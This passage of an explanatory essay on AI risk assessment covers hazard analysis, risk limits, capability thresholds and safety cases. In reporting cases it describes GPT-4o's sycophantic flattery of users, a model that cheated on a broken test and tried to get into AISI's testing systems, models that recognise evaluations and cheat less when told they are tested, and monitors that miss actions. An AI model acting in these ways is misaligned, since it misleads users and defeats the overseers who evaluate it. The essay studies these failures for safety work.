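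The diagram also covered only the clinic. Earlier investigations had indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between the clinic and other services, such as their family doctor, and both groups largely missed these risks. Someone in the FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but the group set the question aside because it did not fit the format, and it never reached the final list.

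The chemical industry has a longer record of hazard analysis, which US regulations have required for certain dangerous processes since the early 1990s. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) reports that the US Chemical Safety Board's accident investigations still found analyses in which teams had overlooked or underestimated a hazard. These investigations cover only plants that had accidents, so they can't show how often hazard analyses fail. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists ten common failings, including poor documentation of previous incidents and failure to act on the recommendations of the analysis.

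### Tracing one threat from capability to harm

Scenario modelling breaks a single threat's path from capability to harm into measurable steps. Campos and colleagues suggest doing this for the most severe and most probable threats, since the number of possible scenarios is endless.

Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's files until it pays the attackers. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to collect targets, write the malicious code, and write messages that persuade staff to let the attackers in. The table shows one way to set out the path of such an attack.

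| Stage | What someone could measure | Where a safeguard could act |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the relevant abilities | Results of hacking tests on a version that does not refuse | Delaying release; protecting the weights from theft |
| The group gets access | How often banned users return | Identity checks; keeping the strongest features for trusted users |
| It collects targets | Time saved compared with searching by hand | Monitoring that links requests from the same account |
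| It writes malicious code | How often testers can get past the model's refusals | Refusals; automated monitoring; account bans |
| It writes convincing messages | How many volunteers a message fools in an agreed trial | Email filters; checking unusual requests by phone |
| It breaks in and locks the files | Time until defenders notice | Software updates; separate networks |
| The victim loses its services | Hours needed to restore them | Offline backups; emergency plans |

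OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published policy on severe risks, describes three kinds of safeguard against malicious users. The model can refuse to help and resist attempts to get round the refusal, monitors can catch people it does help, or the developer can give access only to people it trusts. All three act within the first five rows, while most of the safeguards in the later rows belong to the victims.

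The developer will find some stages much easier to recognise than others. A request for code that locks every file on a network is suspicious by itself, but a request for a list of accountancy firms and their finance managers could come from any sales team. The group could also use a different company's model for each stage, so no single developer would see them all.

Writing out the stages helps a team choose its tests. Some criminals can already buy working ransomware code. If a group has the code but writes poor Italian, the model may help it most with messages to Italian companies, which a coding test, the obvious choice for ransomware, would not reveal. OpenAI's evaluations in August 2026 concerned the first row. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached "Critical",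 the higher of its two capability thresholds for hacking. Estimating the harm would also require information about the other six rows, and experts can put a probability on each.

A scenario covers only the path that its writers imagined. In open-ended red-teaming, testers look for other paths by exploring the model without a fixed list of dangers. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. A tester who gives such a model a pile of specialist papers may find that it can help a weapon-maker with more than it learned in training. An assessor who had assumed it could not would then have to revise the scenario. If the testers all think like attackers, they may overlook harm to people using the model in good faith.

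### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change rewarded the model in training for responses that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

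Before launch, the automated tests generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI gave the automated and A/B test results more weight than the testers' vague unease and launched the new version, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

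The release finished on Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI already knew about this threat. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, some researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, and the company's written principles for model behaviour explicitly discouraged flattery. But the release tests did not check for it. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, whereas sycophancy put the users themselves at risk. The A/B test was also a poor check for sycophancy, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had probably helped to cause it. People often like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model could get better ratings.

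OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The most important change is probably that qualitative evidence can now stop a release even when the A/B test looks good, though someone still has to judge how uneasy a tester must be to justify stopping it.

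### How threats enter and leave the list

Organisations usually record the threats they have found in a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues want the register to include the scope, assumptions, methods and changes between versions, which would let an auditor see when an entry was removed.

New entries in a list of possible failures often come from incidents. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failures to their list after reading the incident reports. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a pilot in which a safety officer treated a newly reported problem as relevant to the risk assessment only if it could expose someone to unintended radiation. This rule kept the assessment manageable, but it would have excluded most of the delays and appointment problems at Gilmore and Rowbottom's hospital.

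OpenAI cannot wait for incidents when the harm would be catastrophic. In its framework, a capability becomes a "tracked category", with tests before release and safeguards tied to the results, if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible.** Someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
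- **Severe.** The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new.** Nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly prevent it once it was under way.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's tracked categories have been biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also keeps "research categories" for capabilities that do not yet qualify for tracking. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research categories, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

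OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework. It had previously assessed whether a model could manipulate people on a large scale, for instance to swing an election. It now said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, pointing to its definition of severe harm, and that it would rely on rules for users and on monitoring after release. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, thought it was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI found it reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than a weapons attack. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about developers giving a risk lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing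 it.

The researcher has a point, because a release cannot depend on a test that nobody can run. But whether a threat is measurable depends on the state of testing as well as on the threat. Requiring measurability therefore makes it hardest to add the threats people understand least to the list with the strictest conditions. The fifth criterion also makes it harder to add slow harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in elections. OpenAI could have kept persuasion under study as a research category, but it did not.

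In May 2026, OpenAI again listed manipulation as a threat, this time in a second framework that explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a much lower bar for severity, which includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. "Harmful manipulation" is one of its four categories, but OpenAI calls its approach to this category "exploratory", sets no capability levels for it and still prefers monitoring after release. This means OpenAI has not defined a test result for manipulation that would stop a launch.

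### Can anyone manage an unknown threat?

Somebody already knows about many of the threats that teams miss. The missed antibiotic doses were in the hospitals' own database, and OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy. Organisations can find many of these threats by using more than one method, checking the results against incident records, and including people from outside the team. Campos and colleagues find that AI developers' policies generally lack a systematic process for identifying risks, so developers could still find more of the threats that are foreseeable.

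Some threats are unforeseeable, or close to it. One of Gilmore and Rowbottom's 38 incidents was a software fault that the manufacturer judged rare and unpredictable. It produced a treatment plan that the machine could not deliver, so no patient received it. Gilmore and Rowbottom concluded that protection against such faults has to come from general precautions and skilled staff.

For an AI model, general precautions include staged release, monitoring and the ability to withdraw the model. An organisation can take them without having identified a specific threat. They worked fairly well for GPT-4o, because the fault showed up in ordinary conversations and OpenAI could replace the model on its own servers. They would not have worked if OpenAI had published the weights, or if the first sign of trouble had been an epidemic.

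A developer can also estimate how much it has missed by giving two red teams the same model, keeping them apart and comparing their findings, as Potts and colleagues did with the clinic. If the lists barely overlapped, the developer would have good reason to keep looking before release. Even a large overlap could leave threats unfound, because two teams with similar training are likely to miss the same things.

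## How is it decided how much risk is acceptable?

After identifying a threat, an organisation still has to decide whether to accept the risk. The ambulance service could easily choose its limit by copying the number of calls that dispatchers already delayed without the tool. Few organisations have such a figure, and anyone who sets a limit on deaths has to declare that some number above zero is acceptable. Regulators of factories, aircraft and nuclear reactors have done so publicly for decades, while AI developers have mostly avoided it.

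### Limits in older industries

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands according to one person's chance of dying from an activity in a year.

| Band | Annual risk of death | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
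| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | Reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Keep up good practice; usually nothing more |

The ceiling is ten times stricter for the public, on whom someone else has imposed the risk.

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, means that a company must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote for inspectors of major chemical sites and has since withdrawn, reduces this to two questions for the operator: what more can I do, and why have I not done it? In 2008, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million. It mentioned a suggestion that companies whose risks are close to the highest tolerable level should spend up to ten times the benefit.

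Suppose new valves at a chemical plant would prevent an average of 0.01 deaths a year for 20 years. Preventing those 0.2 deaths is valued at £330,000. If the plant's risk were near the bottom of the tolerable band, the company could refuse to pay much more than that, but near the top it might have to pay ten times as much, or £3.3 million. HSE had no settled rule for how the multiple should rise in between.

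The ceilings seldom decide whether a risk is acceptable. Even in construction, the death rate in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. Public feeling often matters more. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. Such activities had a low historical death rate, but after a public consultation the government introduced a kind of licensing that it normally reserved for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. HSE describes its figures as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, argues that people often misunderstand them.

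HSE has a separate limit for disasters. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency of an accident killing 50 or more people is above once in 5,000 years. For an accident that kills exactly 50, that limit equals an average of one death a century. The individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would allow one death every ten years among 1,000 neighbours, so HSE is much stricter about deaths that happen all at once. The disaster limit comes from the case of the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers decided it was just tolerable after some improvements.

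Other regulators have been no more systematic. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed limits in several industries and found that most regulators seem to have copied them from another industry or country. Some looked at risks that people already accept, such as driving, and very few weighed costs against benefits in any systematic way. Many regulators now use the same individual limit of one in a million a year, but they disagree widely about disasters. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency for an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from once in a million years to once in 100 billion. (The universe is about 14 billion years old.)

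Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is too strict to test directly, so manufacturers calculate the failure rate from how often parts fail and how those failures combine. The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), treats such calculations as a supplement to engineering judgement. The rule behind the guidance also prohibits any design in which a single failure could bring down the aircraft, however low the calculated probability. The FAA does not ask for a probability where it thinks nobody can work one out. For evacuation equipment, for example, it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability, because too many different things can lead to an emergency evacuation.

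Nuclear regulators often set a limit on an event that comes before the harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a goal of no more than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. A hundred reactors that just met this goal would have about one such accident a century. Core damage may not hurt anyone outside the plant, because the containment building may hold in the radioactive material. But engineers can estimate how often core damage will happen with fewer assumptions than they need to estimate deaths. The NRC uses its safety goals to write general regulations, not to license individual plants.

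### Risk matrices

Organisations without good figures often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, usually with a traffic-light colour. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), risk matrices are popular because they are simple and people can fill them in with little or no data.

The smallest possible risk matrix has one dividing line for probability, such as 50%, and one for loss, such as 1 million. A risk above both lines is high, a risk above only one is medium, and a risk below both is low.

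| Risk | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% chance of losing 1.1 million | High | 605,000 |
| 45% chance of losing 10 million | Medium | 4.5 million |
| 65% chance of losing 200,000 | Medium | 130,000 |
| 40% chance of losing 700,000 | Low | 280,000 |
| 10% chance of losing 1.3 million | Medium | 130,000 |

The top-ranked risk has an expected loss about seven times smaller than that of the risk below it. Someone especially worried about very large losses would find the ranking even worse.

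In the last three rows, likelihood falls as severity rises, and the largest risk gets the matrix's lowest rating. Choosing among those three at random would give a better result. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that matrices can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity move in opposite directions. This pattern is quite common because many situations combine frequent small problems with rare large ones (Eight to Late blog, 2009).

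A finer grid adds lines, and the matrix can still rank risks on either side of each line in the wrong order. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because each must judge how severe an uncertain outcome is. A matrix may still help a group start discussing risks, but Cox concluded that nobody can use its categories to allocate a safety budget effectively.

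### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, a developer might decide that releasing a model must not raise the annual chance of a biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. A capability threshold, like Karnofsky's tripwire for weapons advice, is a limit on what the model can do. The risk from a capability depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to the model and how well everyone else has prepared.

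Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that developers were publishing capability thresholds but had no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of the harm they would accept. Capability thresholds are preferred mainly because developers can test a capability but have very little evidence for estimating the risk. There are few past incidents, and the information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about potential attackers. A capability threshold therefore has much the same role as the core-damage goal, because both apply to a step on the way to harm that people can assess more reliably than the harm itself.

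Koessler and colleagues observed that when developers set thresholds, they mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be. It can also make thresholds inconsistent. For example, a company's hacking threshold might allow a hundred times as much expected harm as its biological one without anyone noticing.

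Koessler and colleagues recommend combining limits on risk with limits on capabilities. A developer would first decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and then base its decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. They consider risk estimates still too unreliable to settle whether a model is released, but an estimate above the limit could oblige the company to tell its board or a regulator.

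A firm limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates of risk. One remedy is to ask different assessors about different stages of an attack, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the final estimate.

Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both think regulators should ultimately set the limit, because the public bears the risk. EU rules now call for measurable acceptance criteria, but no government has set a figure for AI like the one in aviation. Campos et al. point out that a developer without an explicit limit implicitly accepts whatever risk remains after its chosen safeguards, and outsiders usually cannot tell how large that risk is.

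### Paired indicators

Campos and colleagues suggest turning a limit on risk into something staff can check. A developer chooses a measurable sign of danger (a key risk indicator) and a measurable sign that the safeguards work (a key control indicator). If the risk indicator reaches X, the control indicator must reach Y. The developer sets X and the acceptable risk, then uses a model of how the harm would happen to work out Y.

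Their fictional example uses Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, the developer must protect it to a specified security level to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. As in Karnofsky's if-then commitments, a developer that cannot reach the required level must pause development, but here the triggering score and the required security level both follow from a stated limit on risk.

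Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks a year on a group of companies, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs 2 million. The expected loss is

100 × 0.05 × 2 million = 10 million a year.

A new AI model would raise the number of attempts to 150 and the success rate to 8%, so the expected loss would become

150 × 0.08 × 2 million = 24 million a year.

If only 5 million of added loss is acceptable, safeguards must remove 9 million of the 14 million increase, or about 64%.

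Whether they meet the limit depends on which factor they reduce. If they bring the number of attempts back to 100 but leave the success rate at 8%, the loss is 16 million, which is over the limit. If they bring the success rate back to 5% but leave the number of attempts at 150, the loss is 15 million, which just meets it.

The developer still has to work out which test result corresponds to 64%. Suppose it uses a filter to block harmful requests, and any attacker the filter stops goes back to the old methods. If every attacker tries five times, and each try has the same independent chance of getting through, a filter that blocks 64% of requests will let about 89% of attackers succeed at least once. To stop 64% of attackers, the filter has to block about 92% of requests.

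### Safety margins

The 8% success rate was an estimate. If the true figure is 12%, the expected loss is 36 million, safeguards must remove about 81% of the increase, and the filter has to block about 96% of requests. A developer that aimed to block exactly 92% would then exceed its limit without knowing it.

A safety margin is the gap an organisation keeps between its threshold and the point of unacceptable risk, to allow for errors like this one. The developer could require the stronger filter from the start, or require the 92% filter at a lower hacking score. HSE describes a similar practice for workplace chemicals. Specialists look for the highest exposure at which studies have found no harm, then apply an uncertainty factor to set the permitted level.

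No uncertainty factor has been established for AI capabilities. Campos and colleagues ask developers to aim for an upper bound on a model's dangerous abilities by working at least as hard to draw them out in tests as an attacker would. They also ask developers to repeat the tests at set intervals, because people find ways to get more out of a finished model with better prompts and tools. The safety margin has to cover whatever the model might gain before the next test.

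A wider margin causes more false alarms, so choosing its width involves the same trade-off as deciding whether a test is worth the resources it takes. Nuclear regulators combine margins with other safeguards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, treats them as one layer of defence-in-depth.

### Adding up different risks

A developer can meet every one of its limits and still create a large total risk. If it accepts a 1% annual chance of disaster in each of ten independent scenarios, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10% a year. The narrower each category is, the stricter its limit has to be. US regulators of rocket launches used to set a limit of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same.

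Campos and colleagues compare a risk limit to a budget. A developer that wants its model to be good at programming could allow more risk from hacking and less from everything else. They define the overall limit as the risk society will accept from all AI systems combined, so companies would have to share the budget. If five developers each used all of it, the public would face up to five times the risk it had agreed to.

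A budget needs a common unit, but there is no agreed way to convert some harms into others. HSE notes that there are no generally accepted weights for comparing a child's death with an elderly person's, or for irreversible effects on future generations. A developer can avoid the problem by setting separate limits for deaths and financial losses, but then it can't say whether a model that makes fraud easier and weapons harder to build is safer overall.

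### Added risk, compared with what?

Criminals attacked companies before AI existed, so it would make little sense to hold a developer responsible for all the losses from such attacks. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer to limit the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing problem. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

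Choosing the baseline is difficult. In the example above, the new model adds 14 million a year compared with a world without it. But if a rival has already released an equally capable model with no safeguards, attackers can use that one, so the new model adds almost nothing. By this measure, the developer could release the new model without safeguards too.

This argument is partly reasonable, because holding back one model achieves little once a rival has matched it. But the rival could use the same argument if it expected the first developer to release anyway. Both models would then be available, companies would lose an extra 14 million a year, and each developer would count its own contribution to that loss as zero. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

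Losses can also build up in small steps. If each new model adds 4 million to the annual losses that existing models cause, every release stays under a limit of 5 million, but after ten releases the annual loss has risen by 40 million. Measuring from a fixed starting point, such as the losses in a particular year before the models existed, would prevent this, but it would leave the developer of the second model with a limit that its rival had already used up. Some developers' policies now have clauses about what competitors have released, so whether a safeguard is required can depend on the choice of starting point.

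### Putting numbers on AI misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to estimate such losses. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success, as in the example above.

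One way to estimate an attack's chance of success is to break it into steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Modest help at each step can therefore raise the overall chance considerably. An attack with five steps, each 60% likely to work, succeeds about 8% of the time. If AI raises every step to 70%, the attack succeeds about 17% of the time. Errors in the estimates compound in the same way.

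The team first estimated the losses when attackers make little or no use of AI. Experts then judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task from Cybench or from BountyBench, another set of hacking tasks. For each factor, they gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed one another's reasoning and estimated again, in what is known as a Delphi study. A computer drew thousands of random values from the ranges to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

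This takes a lot of expert time. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and the nine who agreed covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used five simulated experts, each of which was the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted with a different professional background.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the reduction came from the method. These experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which excluded some of the rare, very large losses and lowered the average.

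Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario, and their estimates give some idea of the uncertainty. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The human average was also above the middle half of the human experts' range of estimates, so a few extreme possibilities accounted for much of it. One human expert predicted a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

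The models also assume that attackers can use the AI without restriction and that defenders do not improve, and both assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results can help with comparisons, such as judging which attacks deserve attention first, though eight of the nine scenarios rely on the simulated experts.

One objection is that a figure built from so many guesses looks more exact than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about forecasts of AI catastrophe also applies here, though less strongly, because there are records of past cybercrime. Touzet and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that experts may give too much weight to a recent, widely discussed failure. The same dispute arose in the 1980s, when the NRC proposed a policy on nuclear accidents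 and environmental groups objected that it relied too heavily on calculated probabilities. The NRC revised the policy partly in response.

Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "medium" may mean very different things, but if one expects 50 more attackers and the other expects 500, they can look for evidence about how many to expect. They also point out that nuclear power and aviation took decades to refine their methods. The reply is convincing for estimates that outsiders can examine and correct, but much less so for a figure a company calculates privately the week before a launch.

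Even a rough estimate can settle some decisions. Suppose the estimated added loss of 14 million could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, putting the true figure between 1.4 million and 140 million. If the limit is 500,000, the model fails anywhere in that range. If the limit is 5 million, the model could pass or fail, so the developer needs better evidence or a wider margin.

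## What evidence can justify a release?

A risk limit is useful only if an organisation can tell whether its product meets the limit. The developer of a frontier model usually has to combine several kinds of evidence, each with gaps, and someone then has to judge whether the combined evidence is enough to justify a release.

### Kinds of evidence

A capability evaluation is most informative when the model succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can carry out simulated cyberattacks, and a model's success proves that it has the ability. Failure is harder to interpret, because a better prompt or a longer run might have worked.

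Test results also go out of date. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was significantly better than its predecessors at multi-step attacks but still failed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system. A later version of Mythos passed Cooling Tower in 3 out of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, so anyone relying on the earlier failure would have needed to test again.

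Cheating can make a score meaningless. AISI once set up a hacking test incorrectly, making it unsolvable. The model under test kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. AISI uses a monitor to count such attempts, but treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss some.

Safeguard tests measure whether protections withstand deliberate attempts to get round them, and their results apply only to what the testers attacked. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described red-teaming of the system that monitors its models during training. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that the red-teamers had tested one key component rather than the full system. A system can fail even when one of its components works perfectly, for instance if a monitor recognises every dangerous action but sends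 its alerts to an inbox nobody reads.

Human studies measure what people can do with a model. Researchers might give 50 novices a laboratory task and the model, and another 50 the same task and a search engine. If 8 succeed with the model and 5 without it, the model seems to have raised the success rate from 10% to 16%, but with groups this small, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 19. Larger groups narrow that range, but volunteers who spend a few days on a harmless substitute task may still give up sooner than a terrorist group would.

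A limited trial tests the product in real conditions on a small scale. The ambulance service could run its tool for two weeks without showing dispatchers the rankings. It would soon learn whether live transcripts arrive too late to be useful, but only about 38 cardiac arrest calls would come in, too few to tell it much about how often the tool misranks them. Even if the tool ranked all 38 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 7.6%, or 76 delayed calls a year.

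Field monitoring continues after release and can reveal uses that nobody planned. By then people are already exposed to the hazard, and monitoring picks up only harm that someone notices and connects to the product. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are becoming harder to monitor. Developers commonly have a second AI model review an agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties this review depends on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

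### How much does a clean record rule out?

Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get a harmful answer from a model, and it refuses every time. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

At 95% confidence, the result rules out only failure rates above about 0.1%. If people use the model a million times a day, it could still fail about 1,000 times a day.

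According to a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, a model that completes n trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/n. If the model is used a million times a day, testers would need about three million trials without a failure to show that it fails no more than once a day.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use. Thirty rewordings of each of 100 questions make 3,000 trials, but if the model treats all rewordings of a question alike, the testers have in effect run only 100, which cannot rule out a failure rate of 3%. Attackers also make it hard for trials to represent real use, because they choose the requests most likely to work and share the ones that succeed. A low failure rate on ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to attackers' requests.

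A 0.1% failure rate might be tolerable if it means a thousand wrong recipes a day, but not if it means a thousand usable sets of instructions for a weapon.

### How much is a pass worth?

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test gives each model a pass or a fail. The test wrongly fails 5% of the safe models. The table compares a version of the test that catches 70% of the dangerous models with one that catches 30%.

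| Out of 1,000 models | Test catches 70% | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 30 | 70 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it passes | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it fails | 61% | 40% |

Passing the weaker test lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to 7.6%, which hardly justifies a release. A failure on either version of the test is still worth taking seriously.

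The developer usually doesn't know how often its safety test catches dangerous models, because measuring that requires models it already knows to be dangerous. It can train some models to misbehave on purpose and count how many the test catches, but a model that picked up bad behaviour accidentally might be harder to catch.

A second test helps if it misses dangerous models for different reasons than the first. If two independent tests each catch 70% of dangerous models, a model that passed both would have a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If the same weakness lets a dangerous model through both tests, passing the second adds almost no evidence of safety.

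Models that suspect they are being tested create this kind of shared weakness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in AISI's tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests might appear harmless during evaluation and behave differently in use. For example, a test that would catch 70% of dangerous models if they were unaware of it might catch 30% or fewer if they recognised it.

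A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion, though. Anthropic asks its models to behave the same way whether or not they think someone is watching, and if a model did so, the 96% would be harmless. It would be more useful to measure how much the suspicion changes behaviour. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of this.

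A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the same line barely changed the rate, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, so the drop is not a sound basis for correcting other test results. But it does show why a developer needs to measure the effect before relying on a pass.

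### A small safety case

A safety case sets out which conclusion each partial result supports, since this is easy to lose track of with so many results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, because a tool that is safe in one control room may not be safe in another.

For the ambulance service, the claim could be that the tool will delay no more than two cardiac-arrest calls a year in this control room. The argument divides that claim into smaller ones that must all be true, and gives evidence for each.

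| Step in the argument | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The tool and its safeguard rarely rank a cardiac arrest too low | 3 mistakes in 5,000 test calls, which allows up to about 1.6 delayed calls a year | The recordings may leave out calls that cut off early |
| The test calls resemble this city's calls | A comparison of callers' languages, times of day and line quality | The recordings came from a neighbouring city |
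| The tool works on live calls as it did on recordings | The silent two-week trial | Only about 38 cardiac arrests |
| The service keeps using the version it tested | A contract that bans unannounced updates, and a daily check of the version number | The transcription software could change instead |

The figure of 1.6 in the second row may be too low. The service had a good reason to test its safeguard on another city's recordings, but the result may not carry over if one caller in twenty speaks a second language there and one in five does in its own city. The main claim depends on this detail, which would be easy to miss in a folder of test reports, so the service should collect new recordings of its own before release.

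A developer can make the same kind of argument for a frontier model by claiming that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards would stop anyone from using it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation, and to encourage companies to write and share them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Developers also can't combine the failure rates of individual parts, as aircraft manufacturers do, because a language model has no list of such parts.

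### Does arguing for safety make people overlook danger?

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson would rather engineers tried to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. She cited the Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose safety case had missed a fatal fire hazard.

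The ambulance service could easily make this mistake. Someone filling in the second row might compare the times of day in the two cities, find that they match, and move on without checking languages.

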